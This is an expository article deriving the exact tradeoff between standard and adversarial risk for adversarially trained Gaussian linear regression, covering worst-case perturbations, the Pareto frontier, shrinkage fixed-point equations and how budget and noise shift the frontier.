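# The exact tradeoff between accuracy and robustness in adversarially trained Gaussian linear regression

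## The regression model, the attack and the two risks

Linear regression predicts a number from a list of measurements by giving each measurement a weight and adding up the weighted values. Like other predictors, it can make large errors when someone deliberately alters the input by a small amount in the most harmful direction. The usual defence, adversarial training, fits the model to the worst altered versions of the training data. In experiments with neural networks, it has often lowered the error on altered inputs while raising the error on clean ones. Researchers mostly have to measure this tradeoff for neural networks, but they can calculate it for linear regression with Gaussian inputs.

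Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) derived the first exact results in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*. They found the best tradeoff that any linear predictor can achieve, then the tradeoff that adversarial training achieves when data are limited. Sabelli (2026) extends this analysis in *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* by tracking the coefficients during training with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts them after each new sample.

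### The data and the adversary

An input x is a vector of p independent standard Gaussian numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Its label is

y = ⟨x, θ₀⟩ + w,

where ⟨x, θ₀⟩ is the inner product (multiply matching entries, then add), θ₀ is a fixed vector of p true coefficients that the learner does not know, and w is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance σ₀², independent of x. The learner chooses a coefficient vector θ and predicts ⟨x, θ⟩. The loss on one sample is the squared error (y − ⟨x, θ⟩)². Javanmard and colleagues put a factor of 1/2 in front of this loss when they set up the problem and omit it from their formulas for the risks. The factor has no effect on which θ is best, and everything below omits it.

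Before the learner predicts, an adversary replaces x by x + u, where u is any vector whose Euclidean length ‖u‖ is at most ε. The adversary knows x, y and θ. It cannot change the label, so the learner must still predict the original input's y. *Robust Linear Regression* (Dohmatob and Scetbon, 2023) states this condition for the same model. The limit ε applies to each input separately. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) also treats an adversary that may change some inputs by more than ε if it changes others by less.

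### How large a budget of 0.5 is

The squared length of x has mean p, so a typical input has length about √p. In their main numerical example, Javanmard and colleagues use p = 1000 and a budget of 0.5. A typical input then has length about 31.6, and the adversary can move it by up to about 1.6% of that length.

That small move has a large effect because the coefficient vector is long too. In the model, ‖θ₀‖² grows like V²p and the noise variance σ₀² like σ²p, where the signal strength V and the noise level σ are constants. The example sets both to 1, so ‖θ₀‖ and the standard deviation of the noise are each about 31.6. If the learner uses θ₀ itself, moving x by 0.5 along θ₀ changes the prediction by 0.5 × 31.6, or about 15.8, which is half a standard deviation of the noise. A move of the same length in a random direction would typically change the prediction by only about 0.5, which is smaller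 by a factor of roughly √p.

The signal and the noise grow with p only because of the choice of units. Dividing every label by √p gives a true coefficient vector of length V and noise with standard deviation σ, for any p. This also divides squared errors by p, which is why both risks below include a factor of 1/p. The budget ε does not change.

Dohmatob and Scetbon call an attack "genuinely small" if its strength becomes negligible relative to the average length of an input as the dimension grows. A fixed ε meets this definition here, since ε/√p goes to zero, but its effect on the prediction, measured against the noise, does not fade. The size of ε is meaningful only relative to the scale of the inputs. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, point out that shrinking all inputs by some factor and enlarging the coefficients by the same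 factor leaves every prediction unchanged but makes a fixed budget more powerful by that factor. For example, a budget of 0.5 on inputs of length 31.6 is the same attack as a budget of about 0.016 on inputs of length 1. Budgets from different papers can therefore be compared only after accounting for the scale of the inputs.

### The worst perturbation

The residual e = y − ⟨x, θ⟩ is the error on the clean input. After the adversary adds u to x, the error is e − ⟨u, θ⟩. The vector u has p entries, but it affects the error only through the single number r = ⟨u, θ⟩, which makes the problem easy.

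By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |r| is at most ‖u‖‖θ‖ and therefore at most ε‖θ‖. Vectors u that point along θ, or directly against it, produce every value of r in that range. The adversary's task is thus to choose r between −ε‖θ‖ and ε‖θ‖ so that (e − r)² is as large as possible. A parabola that opens upwards takes its largest value on an interval at one of the two ends, here at the end farther from e. If e is positive the adversary picks r = −ε‖θ‖, and if e is negative it picks r = ε‖θ‖. The worst perturbation is

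u = −ε · sign(e) · θ/‖θ‖,

and the worst-case loss is

(|e| + ε‖θ‖)².

Ribeiro and Schön prove the formula this way. Javanmard and colleagues use a longer proof based on the optimality conditions for a quadratic function on a ball. If the coefficient vector has length 31.6, the budget is 0.5 and the clean residual is 10, the adversary adds 15.8 to the size of the error, and the loss rises from 100 to about 666.

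The attack always shifts the input along the direction of θ, and only the sign of the shift varies between inputs. To choose the sign, the adversary uses y to determine whether the prediction is too high or too low.

### Why the attack penalises long coefficient vectors

Multiplied out, the worst-case loss has three terms:

e² + 2ε‖θ‖|e| + ε²‖θ‖².

The learner minimises the average of this expression, which penalises the length of θ as well as the errors. When θ is long, small changes of input can change the prediction a lot, and the adversary exploits this. The last term is the penalty of ridge regression, a standard method that minimises the average squared error plus a constant times ‖θ‖². The middle term has no counterpart in ridge regression. It multiplies the length of θ by the size of the residual, so the penalty on a long vector increases when the fit is poor, whether from noise or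 from wrong coefficients.

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, compared the two methods on a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each. As they raised the budget in one method and the ridge penalty in the other, the fitted coefficients shrank along very similar paths, except that adversarial training at large budgets set all coefficients to exactly zero. The middle term explains the difference. Start at θ = 0 and lengthen θ slightly in the most useful direction. Over a training sample (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), the sum of squared errors falls at a rate of 2‖Σ yᵢxᵢ‖ per unit of length, while the middle term rises at a rate of 2ε Σ|yᵢ|. Leaving zero therefore does not pay once

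ε ≥ ‖Σ yᵢxᵢ‖ / Σ|yᵢ|,

which is the threshold that Ribeiro and colleagues prove. The ridge penalty is flat at zero, so some small nonzero θ always improves on θ = 0 unless the inputs and labels in the sample have no correlation at all.

Their version of the worst-case loss also covers other measures of perturbation size. If the adversary may change every entry of x by up to ε, the sum of the absolute coefficients replaces ‖θ‖, and training behaves much like the Lasso, which sets many coefficients to zero. The exact tradeoff below applies only to perturbations measured by Euclidean length.

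### Standard risk and adversarial risk

The two risks are averages over a fresh pair (x, y) that played no part in training. On such a pair the clean residual is

e = w + ⟨x, θ₀ − θ⟩.

The inner product of a standard Gaussian vector with a fixed vector is Gaussian, and its variance is the squared length of the fixed vector. The noise is Gaussian and independent of x. So e is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance

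R = σ₀² + ‖θ − θ₀‖².

The standard risk (SR) is the expected squared error on a clean input, divided by p:

SR = R/p.

For the adversarial risk (AR) one averages the three terms of the worst-case loss, with the test budget ε_test in place of ε. The mean of e² is R, and the last term is a constant. The middle term needs the mean of |e|. For a standard Gaussian variable the mean absolute value is √(2/π), about 0.798, and for a Gaussian variable with standard deviation √R it is √(2/π) · √R. Hence

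AR = (R + ε_test²‖θ‖² + 2√(2/π) ε_test‖θ‖√R)/p.

Both risks depend on θ only through its distance from θ₀ and its length, and the exact results rely on this. Dohmatob and Scetbon observe that R is smallest at θ = θ₀ while ‖θ‖ is smallest at θ = 0, so reducing one can increase the other. They use the same formula for inputs with correlated entries and for other measures of length, but in those cases they estimate the best adversarial risk only up to constant factors.

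Ribeiro and Schön give a rougher rule that needs no Gaussian assumption: the expected worst-case loss lies between one and two times R + ε_test²‖θ‖². With Gaussian residuals, the upper factor drops to 1 + √(2/π), about 1.80, and the loss reaches this upper bound when √R equals ε_test‖θ‖. The rule is accurate enough to show when an attack is dangerous, but too loose to locate a best tradeoff, because competing predictors often differ in loss by less than the gap between the two bounds.

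The effect of the middle term is clearest when the learner has found θ₀ exactly. With V = σ = 1 and ε_test = 0.5, the standard risk is then 1, all of it due to noise, and the adversarial risk is 1 + 0.80 + 0.25, or about 2.05. An adversary who did not know y and chose the sign of the perturbation by tossing a coin would raise the risk only to 1.25. The middle term adds the remaining 0.80 because an adversary who knows y can push each prediction further in the direction of the error already caused by noise.

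*Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (Xing, Zhang and Cheng, 2020) mostly measures the error against the noiseless target ⟨x, θ₀⟩ instead of y, which leaves out this interaction. By that measure, θ₀ has no clean error for the adversary to enlarge, its risk in the example is 0.25, and the noise level σ disappears from the formula. When the error is measured against y, a long θ adds more to the risk as the noise grows, so σ affects which predictor is most robust.

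### Pareto optimality

There may be no predictor that minimizes both risks. A pair (SR, AR) is Pareto optimal if no θ does at least as well on both risks and better on one. The Pareto-optimal pairs make up the frontier.

The same example (V = σ = 1, ε_test = 0.5) gives the following values:

| Coefficient vector | SR | AR |
|---|---|---|
| θ₀ | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.6 θ₀ | 1.16 | 1.77 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

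The true coefficients θ₀ are Pareto optimal, since every other vector has a higher standard risk. But they perform poorly against this adversary, with a slightly higher adversarial risk than the zero vector, which always predicts zero. The zero vector is not Pareto optimal, because 0.6 θ₀ has lower standard and adversarial risk. Pareto optimality does not rank θ₀ against 0.6 θ₀. Moving from θ₀ to 0.6 θ₀ lowers the adversarial risk by 0.28 and raises the standard risk by 0.16, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how often one expects an attack.

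The frontier ranges over all vectors θ, including those that one could compute only by knowing θ₀. It therefore bounds every method of fitting a linear predictor, however much data or computing power the method uses.

### Limited data and the two budgets

In practice, a learner must estimate θ from n training samples. If n grows while p stays fixed, ordinary least squares converges to θ₀, so the effect of limited data disappears. To preserve that effect, the theory uses the proportional limit, in which n and p both go to infinity while n/p tends to a fixed number δ, the sample-to-dimension ratio. With p = 1000, a ratio of 2 means 2000 samples. A ratio below 1 means more coefficients than samples, which is the overparametrised case. In the same limit, σ₀²/p tends to σ² and ‖θ₀‖²/p tends to V².

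The estimate, which we may call θ̂, depends on a random training sample, and so do its risks. In the proportional limit this randomness averages out. Javanmard and colleagues prove that ‖θ̂ − θ₀‖²/p and ‖θ̂‖/√p converge in probability to fixed numbers, so that two learners with different samples of the same large size end up with nearly the same risks. If α² and m stand for those two limits, the formulas become

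SR → σ² + α²,

AR → σ² + α² + ε_test²m² + 2√(2/π) ε_test m √(σ² + α²).

What remains is to find α and m for a given method of training.

Adversarial training chooses the θ that minimises the average worst-case loss on the training sample,

(1/n) Σ (|yᵢ − ⟨xᵢ, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖)².

This function is convex in θ, so every local minimum is a global minimum. Its ε is the training budget, the attack strength that the learner prepares for. The test budget ε_test is the attack strength that the finished predictor faces, and it can differ from ε. The learner can choose ε freely. At ε = 0 adversarial training is ordinary least squares, and a larger ε shortens the coefficient vector. Javanmard and colleagues hold ε_test at 0.5 and vary ε. Each ε yields one pair (SR, AR), and the pairs for all ε at a given δ form the algorithmic curve. No part of that curve can lie below the frontier for the same test budget,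 and the distance between them is due to limited data and any shortcoming of the training method.

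## Population calculation: the best tradeoff with unlimited data

With unlimited data, a learner could find θ₀ and the noise level exactly, and would only have to choose which vector θ to use against a given adversary. Javanmard and colleagues solve this problem directly from the two risks, without a training sample. Every Pareto-optimal vector is a shortened copy of θ₀, so the frontier depends on one number, the shrinkage factor s.

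### Combining the two risks

Javanmard and colleagues look for the vector that minimises the weighted sum

λ·SR(θ) + AR(θ)

and repeat this for every weight λ ≥ 0. A large λ favours accuracy on clean inputs. The weight also has a reading in terms of how often attacks happen. If an adversary attacks a randomly chosen fraction q of all inputs, the average loss is (1 − q)·SR + q·AR, and minimising it is the same as minimising the weighted sum with λ = (1 − q)/q. At λ = 1 the adversary attacks half of the inputs, and at λ = 10 one in eleven.

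A vector that minimises the weighted sum for some positive λ must be Pareto optimal, because any vector that lowered one risk without raising the other would have a smaller sum. It is harder to show that this method finds all the Pareto-optimal vectors. We can plot each vector θ as a point, with SR on the horizontal axis and AR on the vertical axis. Points with equal weighted sums lie on a straight line of slope −λ, and minimising the sum means sliding that line down and to the left as far as it can go while still touching a point. If the lower left edge of the plotted region had a dent, the line would stop at points on either side of it, and the method would miss the Pareto-optimal points inside.

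The edge cannot bend inwards, because both risks are convex in θ. A function is convex if its value halfway between two vectors is never more than the average of its values at those vectors. For a fixed perturbation u, the squared error is convex in θ, and it stays convex after taking the worst u for each input and averaging over inputs. At the vector halfway between any two others, each risk is therefore no higher than the average of its values at those two. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) traces a frontier in the same way for an adversary that perturbs the distribution of the data. It also includes the limiting case λ = ∞, which gives the vector with the least standard risk, here θ₀.

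At the other extreme, λ = 0, the sum is just the adversarial risk. If several vectors minimised it, some of them might not be Pareto optimal. Sabelli shows that there is only one minimiser by proving that the adversarial risk is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola in every direction.

### Why the best vectors point along θ₀

Take any vector θ of length ℓ. Its squared distance from θ₀ is

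‖θ − θ₀‖² = ℓ² + ‖θ₀‖² − 2⟨θ, θ₀⟩.

If θ turns while its length stays fixed, only its inner product with θ₀ changes, and this is largest when θ points along θ₀. That direction therefore gives the smallest distance and the lowest standard risk. It also gives the lowest adversarial risk, because the adversary can shift each prediction by ε_test·ℓ whichever way θ points, and the clean errors are smallest along θ₀. Any vector that points elsewhere has higher standard and adversarial risk than the vector of equal length along θ₀, so it cannot be on the frontier.

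This leaves the multiples sθ₀ with s ≥ 0. We can rule out s > 1 because θ₀ is both shorter and more accurate than sθ₀, so the shrinkage factor s lies between 0 and 1.

One factor is enough because the entries of x are independent and have equal variance, so no direction in the input space is special. The frontier depends on the length of θ₀ but not on its direction, and it does not matter whether a few large coefficients or many small ones make up that length. With correlated inputs the answer is more complicated. Xing and colleagues show that the vector with the least adversarial risk is then

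(Σ + γI)⁻¹Σθ₀,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, I is the identity matrix and γ is a number that depends on the budget. This vector stays close to θ₀ in directions where the inputs vary a lot and is much shorter in directions where they vary little. When Σ = I, it reduces to θ₀/(1 + γ), a single shrinkage factor again.

### The frontier as a formula

Putting θ = sθ₀ into the formulas for the two risks, with ‖θ₀‖² = V²p and σ₀² = σ²p, gives

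SR(s) = σ² + (1 − s)²V²,

AR(s) = SR(s) + ε_test²s²V² + 2√(2/π) ε_test sV√SR(s).

Shrinking the coefficients increases the term (1 − s)²V², because a predictor with coefficients that are too small systematically underestimates the size of the signal. But it reduces the last two terms of AR, which contain s² and s. The final term falls a little more slowly than s because the clean error √SR grows as s decreases.

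The tradeoff does not depend on the dimension p, so adding more inputs does not remove it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) contrasts this with a weaker requirement, that a predictor withstand all but a small fraction of the possible perturbations. In Gaussian linear regression, the loss of accuracy from meeting this weaker requirement vanishes as the dimension grows. A random perturbation barely changes the prediction, so the tradeoff that remains in high dimensions comes from the rare perturbations that point along θ.

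The frontier runs from s = s* to s = 1, where s* is the value that minimizes adversarial risk. Within this range, a smaller s lowers adversarial risk but raises standard risk, so every value is Pareto optimal. Below s*, reducing s raises both risks, so those values are not on the frontier.

On that stretch one can also eliminate s. The first formula gives sV = V − √(SR − σ²), and putting this length, written m, into the second gives the frontier as an explicit curve:

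AR = SR + ε_test²m² + 2√(2/π) ε_test m√SR, with m = V − √(SR − σ²).

Dohmatob and Scetbon fix a limit on the standard risk and ask for the lowest adversarial risk among all models within that limit. This equation gives that minimum.

### The example with V = σ = 1 and a budget of 0.5

With these values, the formulas become SR = 1 + (1 − s)² and AR = SR + 0.25s² + 0.798s√SR. The table lists points along the frontier from θ₀ to the vector with the least adversarial risk. The second column shows the weight λ that selects each point, and the third shows the corresponding share of attacked inputs.

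| s | λ | Share of inputs attacked | SR | AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∞ | 0% | 1.000 | 2.048 |
| 0.944 | 10 | 9% | 1.003 | 1.980 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 48% | 1.063 | 1.820 |
| 0.6 | 0.23 | 82% | 1.160 | 1.766 |
| 0.517 | 0 | 100% | 1.233 | 1.758 |

Going from θ₀ to the most robust vector lowers AR by 0.290 and raises SR by 0.233. Cutting every coefficient by a quarter, to s = 0.75, lowers AR by 0.228, nearly four fifths of the full reduction, and raises SR by 0.063, only about a quarter of the full increase. Going from s = 0.6 to s = 0.517 lowers AR by only 0.007 but raises SR by 0.073, about ten times as much.

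The frontier is vertical where it leaves θ₀ because θ₀ minimises the standard risk, and a smooth function is flat at its minimum. If the learner shrinks θ₀ by a small fraction h, the standard risk rises by only h²V², while the adversarial risk falls roughly in proportion to h. For h = 0.01, the standard risk rises by 0.0001 and the adversarial risk falls by about 0.013. With noisy labels, θ₀ is therefore never the best choice for a learner who expects any attacks, although the best s may be very close to 1.

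Lowering s from 1 to 0.75 changes all three parts of AR. The squared shift falls from 0.250 to 0.141 and the interaction between the shift and the clean error falls from 0.798 to 0.617, while the clean error rises by 0.063. The interaction accounts for more of the reduction than the squared shift, so a method that ignored it would shrink too little.

Dohmatob and Scetbon approximate the adversarial risk by a simpler expression without the interaction term. For Euclidean attacks, minimizing this expression amounts to ordinary ridge regression on the population, with a penalty equal to the squared budget. For uncorrelated inputs, the resulting vector is θ₀/(1 + ε_test²). Here s = 0.8, which gives a standard risk of 1.040 and an adversarial risk of 1.851, about 5% above the true minimum of 1.758. Dohmatob and Scetbon prove that the adversarial risk of this vector stays within a constant factor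 of the minimum for any budget. They call its standard risk a "free lunch" threshold, because accepting a higher standard risk can improve robustness by at most a constant factor. On the exact curve, the adversarial risk keeps falling beyond this threshold until the standard risk reaches 1.233.

### The fixed-point equations

The explicit curve shows which pairs are achievable, but not which s corresponds to a given weight λ. Proposition 3.2 of Javanmard and colleagues relates s to λ and expresses the frontier in a form that can be compared with the result of adversarial training.

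They differentiate the weighted sum with respect to θ and set the result to zero. With the abbreviation

A = √(σ₀² + ‖θ − θ₀‖²) / ‖θ‖,

which is the typical size of a clean error divided by the length of θ, the condition is

(1 + λ + √(2/π) ε_test/A)(θ − θ₀) + (ε_test² + √(2/π) ε_test A)θ = 0.

The first part pulls θ towards θ₀ and the second pulls it towards zero. Solving for θ gives θ = θ₀/(1 + γ), so that s = 1/(1 + γ), where γ is the strength of the pull towards zero divided by the strength of the pull towards θ₀:

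γ = (ε_test² + √(2/π) ε_test A) / (1 + λ + √(2/π) ε_test/A).

Each term comes from a recognisable part of the weighted sum:

- In the numerator, ε_test² comes from the squared shift. It is the ridge penalty that Dohmatob and Scetbon use.
- Also in the numerator, √(2/π) ε_test A comes from the interaction term. Shortening θ weakens the adversary's shift, and this is worth more when clean errors are large compared with θ.
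- In the denominator, 1 comes from the clean error inside AR, and λ from the extra weight on SR.
- The last term, √(2/π) ε_test/A, also comes from the interaction. Moving θ towards θ₀ reduces the clean errors that the adversary enlarges.

The interaction term acts in both directions because the learner can reduce a product by reducing either factor. In the example, its net effect is to favour shorter vectors.

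The equation for γ contains A, and A depends on γ in turn. Substituting θ = θ₀/(1 + γ) into the definition of A gives the second equation,

A = (1/V)√((1 + γ)²σ² + γ²V²).

A pair (γ, A) that satisfies both equations is called a fixed point, because putting γ into the second equation and the resulting A into the first gives back the same γ. In the example with λ = 1, we can find it by repeated substitution. If we start with γ = 0, the second equation gives A = 1, and the first then gives γ = 0.271. Further rounds give 0.333, 0.348 and 0.352, and the values settle at 0.354. The best shrinkage factor for a learner who expects attacks on half of all inputs is therefore 1/1.354, or 0.739, which gives a standard risk of 1.068 and an adversarial risk of 1.814.

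The steps all go upwards because shrinking θ reinforces itself. A shorter θ has larger clean errors relative to its length, so A rises. A larger A strengthens the pull towards zero and weakens the pull towards θ₀, so θ shrinks further. In the example, each correction is smaller than the one before, so the process converges.

The number γ is also a ridge penalty, since θ₀/(1 + γ) minimises ‖θ − θ₀‖² + γ‖θ‖². Each point on the frontier therefore solves a ridge problem for some value of γ. Sabelli finds the same expression, with λ = 0, while studying stochastic gradient descent on the adversarial loss. The average update equals that of ridge regression with a penalty and learning rate that change during training. The ratio of coefficient length to clean error, which is 1/A, determines the penalty at every step. At the fixed point, ridge regression with the penalty determined by the coefficients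 gives those same coefficients.

### When the best vector is zero

The derivation requires differentiating the adversarial risk, which has no derivative at θ = 0 because its interaction term is proportional to ‖θ‖ near zero. The definition of A also divides by ‖θ‖. Javanmard and colleagues state their proposition without an exception for this case, but the equations have no finite solution when the zero vector minimises the weighted sum. Repeated substitution would then make γ grow to infinity, which corresponds to s = 0.

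Whether this happens depends on the slope of the weighted sum as s leaves zero,

−2(1 + λ)V² + 2√(2/π) ε_test V√(σ² + V²).

If the slope is negative, some positive s improves on the zero vector and the fixed-point equations hold. Otherwise, by convexity, no positive s does better, so s = 0 is optimal. In the example with λ = 0, the slope is −2 + 1.13 = −0.87, so the equations hold for every weight. A large enough budget makes the slope positive. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that, for training samples, adversarial training sets all coefficients to zero when the budget exceeds a threshold. For λ = 0, the slope changes sign at the unlimited-data limit of that threshold.

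Without label noise, the adversarial risk has two sharp points, one at zero and one at θ₀, where the clean error vanishes. Xing and colleagues study this case and find no stationary point when the minimum of the adversarial risk lies at either of them. Label noise removes the sharp point at θ₀ because it keeps the clean error above zero everywhere, but the sharp point at zero remains.

### What the frontier bounds

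Javanmard and colleagues describe the curve as a limit on any algorithm, but their proof covers only algorithms that output a linear predictor. For these algorithms, the limit also holds for risks averaged over random training samples because, by convexity, an average of achievable pairs cannot fall below the curve. In the example, no method of fitting a linear predictor can bring the adversarial risk below 1.758, or below 1.820 if the standard risk is kept at 1.063. The derivation does not show whether a nonlinear predictor could do better against this adversary.

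The calculation also leaves out the error in estimating θ₀. A learner who knows θ₀ only has to choose s. With a finite sample, the learner must also estimate the direction of θ₀, and shrinking cannot correct an error in direction. Suppose a learner in the example chooses a vector with 0.75 times the length of θ₀ but at an angle of 30 degrees to it. Its risks are 1.263 and 2.077, compared with 1.063 and 1.820 for a vector of the same length in the right direction. The error in direction outweighs the benefit of shrinking, since the unshrunk θ₀ has lower values of both risks. Such errors persist in the proportional limit.

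## Population calculation: how the budget and the noise move the frontier

With unlimited data the learner makes no error in direction, so the frontier depends on only three numbers: the test budget ε_test, the noise level σ and the signal strength V. The example so far has used 0.5, 1 and 1, but other values can change the tradeoff greatly. A budget of 0.5 creates no tradeoff if the labels contain no noise, because the most accurate predictor, θ₀, is also the best one against the adversary. If there is any label noise, every positive budget creates a tradeoff.

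### Two thresholds without noise

Without noise, the only clean errors on the frontier come from shrinking. The predictor sθ₀ has a standard risk of (1 − s)²V², and its adversarial risk is a quadratic function of s,

AR(s) = V²[(1 − s)² + ε_test²s² + 2cε_test s(1 − s)],

where c stands for √(2/π), about 0.80. Xing and colleagues find that the best shrinkage factor depends on where the budget lies:

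- If ε_test is at most c, then s = 1. The true coefficients have the lowest adversarial risk as well as the lowest standard risk, so the frontier is a single point.
- If ε_test lies between c and 1/c, then s = (1 − cε_test)/(1 + ε_test² − 2cε_test).
- If ε_test is at least 1/c, which is √(π/2) or about 1.25, then s = 0, and the most robust predictor always predicts zero.

The lower threshold comes from comparing two small changes. If the learner shortens θ₀ by a small fraction h, the adversary can shift predictions less, which lowers the squared shift by about 2ε_test²V²h. But the predictor now makes clean errors of typical size hV where it made none before, and the adversary enlarges them, which raises the interaction term by about 2cε_test V²h. The squared clean error adds only h²V², which is negligible for small h. Shortening θ₀ therefore lowers the adversarial risk only if ε_test exceeds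 c.

At the other end, replacing the zero vector with hθ₀ lowers the squared clean error by about 2V²h and raises the interaction term by about 2cε_test V²h, so it reduces the risk only if ε_test is below 1/c. The signal strength does not affect either threshold, because every term of the risk is proportional to V².

At a budget of 1, the formula gives s = 0.5. Both θ₀ and the zero vector have an adversarial risk of V² at this budget. With θ₀ there are no clean errors, but the adversary can shift every prediction by V√p. With the zero vector the adversary can't shift the predictions, but the clean errors have a typical size of V√p. Halving θ₀ lowers the risk to 0.90V². This improvement is possible because clean errors vary in size, so their mean absolute value is only c times their root mean square. If they were all the same size, c would be 1, the two thresholds would coincide, and the best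 choice would be θ₀ at budgets below 1 and the zero vector at budgets above 1. With Gaussian errors, s falls gradually but still quickly, from 0.75 at a budget of 0.9 to 0.27 at a budget of 1.1.

The lower threshold exists only because of the interaction term. Dohmatob and Scetbon's approximation omits this term and gives θ₀/(1 + ε_test²) with or without noise. At a budget of 0.5 and without noise, this shrunken vector has an adversarial risk of 0.328V², compared with 0.250V² for θ₀, and its standard risk is also higher. The 31% excess in adversarial risk is within the constant factor that their theorem allows, but it means that the approximation cannot show whether a tradeoff exists at a given budget.

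Xing and colleagues show that when the inputs are correlated, both thresholds also depend on the direction of θ₀. *Precise Accuracy / Robustness Tradeoffs in Regression* (Dohmatob and Scetbon, 2024) locates the corresponding transitions for other norms.

### Why any noise creates a tradeoff

Label noise makes the typical clean error less sensitive to shrinkage near s = 1. The predictor (1 − h)θ₀ has standard risk σ² + h²V², whose square root is about σ + h²V²/(2σ) for small h. The typical clean error therefore grows in proportion to h², whereas without noise it grows in proportion to h. Independent errors combine by adding their squares, so a small shrinkage error adds little to the total when there is noise. For example, a shrinkage error of 0.1 and noise of 1 give a total of about 1.005.

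Shrinking now reduces the length of the predictor and barely changes its typical clean error, so the interaction term falls by about 2cε_test σVh, whereas without noise it rose. Adding the fall in the squared shift, the adversarial risk drops by about

2(ε_test²V² + cε_test σV)h.

This is positive for every positive budget and every positive noise level, so the frontier always has more than one point.

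For small budgets, the same expansion also gives the size of the tradeoff. The two largest effects of shrinking are the fall of 2cε_test σVh in the interaction term and the rise of h²V² in the squared clean error. The net gain is greatest at h = cε_test σ/V. At that point the standard risk has risen by

h²V² = (2/π)ε_test²σ²,

and the adversarial risk has fallen by 2cε_test σVh − h²V², which is also (2/π)ε_test²σ². The most robust predictor thus gives up about as much accuracy on clean inputs as it gains on attacked ones. The signal strength cancels, since a stronger signal calls for less shrinking but makes each unit of shrinking more expensive. With σ = V = 1 and a budget of 0.1, the approximation gives 0.0064 for both changes, and the exact values are 0.0069 and 0.0074.

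This approximation holds only when the budget is small compared with σ/V. When the noise is weak and the budget moderate, the adversarial risk falls by more than the standard risk rises. With σ = 0.1, V = 1 and a budget of 0.5, the most robust predictor has s = 0.93, which raises the standard risk by 0.005 and lowers the adversarial risk by 0.018. As σ goes to zero at this budget, the rise in standard risk vanishes like σ² and the fall in adversarial risk like σ, and the frontier contracts to the single point of the noiseless case. The tradeoff can therefore be too small to matter when the labels are nearly exact.

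Xing and colleagues remark that the risk measured against noisy labels has properties similar to those of their noiseless-target risk. The two risks are alike in their convexity, in the direction of the best vector, and in having a budget beyond which zero is best. They differ in the lower threshold, which disappears from the noisy-label risk whenever σ is positive.

### When predicting zero is the most robust choice

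Noise also lowers the budget at which the learner does best to ignore the inputs. The slope of the adversarial risk at s = 0 stops being negative when

ε_test = √(π/2) · V/√(V² + σ²).

For σ = V = 1 this is 0.886, and for σ = 2V it is 0.56. With labels divided by √p, the zero predictor makes clean errors of typical size √(V² + σ²). Using the inputs can reduce only the signal's part of these errors, but any nonzero coefficient lets the adversary enlarge the whole error, including the part from noise. The larger the share of noise in the error, the smaller the budget at which the adversary's effect outweighs the gain from using the inputs.

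The adversary cannot affect the zero predictor, whose standard and adversarial risks are both V² + σ² at any budget. The lowest achievable adversarial risk therefore never exceeds V² + σ².

The table shows the most robust predictor for several budgets and noise levels, with V = 1. Each cell lists the predictor's shrinkage factor, followed in brackets by the changes in SR and AR relative to θ₀.

| ε_test | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
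|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 (0, 0) | 0.88 (+0.01, −0.02) | 0.78 (+0.05, −0.06) | 0.58 (+0.18, −0.19) |
| 0.5 | 1 (0, 0) | 0.73 (+0.07, −0.11) | 0.52 (+0.23, −0.29) | 0.12 (+0.78, −0.86) |
| 0.75 | 1 (0, 0) | 0.51 (+0.24, −0.35) | 0.20 (+0.65, −0.79) | 0 (+1.00, −1.96) |
| 1 | 0.50 (+0.25, −0.10) | 0.17 (+0.68, −0.82) | 0 (+1.00, −1.60) | 0 (+1.00, −3.19) |
| Zero is best from | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 0.56 |

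A larger budget or more noise never lengthens the most robust predictor. A stronger signal has the opposite effect to more noise, and for a given budget the best shrinkage factor depends only on the ratio σ/V. The column for σ = 0.5 therefore also applies to a problem with σ = 1 and V = 2, but with all changes in risk four times as large.

Standard risk increases by at most V², the increase from ignoring the signal entirely, while the reduction in adversarial risk can grow without limit because the adversarial risk of θ₀ keeps growing with the budget. With σ = 2 and a budget of 1, the adversarial risk is 8.19 for θ₀ and 5 for the zero predictor.

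The most robust predictor can be a poor choice even for a learner who expects many attacks. With σ = 2 and a budget of 0.5, it keeps 12% of θ₀ and has an adversarial risk of 4.99, barely below the 5 from always predicting zero. Halving θ₀ instead gives an adversarial risk of 5.13 and a standard risk of 4.25. Compared with using θ₀ itself, this achieves 83% of the possible reduction in adversarial risk and raises standard risk by about a third as much as the most robust predictor does.

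On a plot with SR on the horizontal axis and AR on the vertical axis, a larger budget raises the frontier. The left end, at θ₀, moves straight up because its SR stays at σ². The right end moves up and to the right until it reaches the zero predictor, where both risks equal V² + σ², and stays there for all larger budgets. More noise shifts the frontier up and to the right, and also widens its range of SR until the right end reaches the zero predictor.

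### Does the adversary see the label?

All of the results for σ > 0 use errors measured against the noisy label y. If errors are measured against the noiseless target ⟨x, θ₀⟩, as Xing and colleagues mostly do, the thresholds for σ = 0 hold at every σ. Whether there is a tradeoff can therefore depend on the choice of target. With σ = V = 1 and a budget of 0.5, the predictor with the lowest adversarial risk is θ₀ for the noiseless target and 0.517 θ₀ for the noisy label.

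Without an adversary, both definitions would rank predictors in the same order, because the expected squared error against y equals the expected squared error against ⟨x, θ₀⟩ plus the noise variance. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, study attacks on inputs when the regression function is smooth but not necessarily linear, and they measure error against the noiseless value. They show that, for squared loss, this error equals the largest expected error against y that an adversary can cause without knowing y, minus the noise variance. The two definitions therefore differ in whether the adversary knows y.

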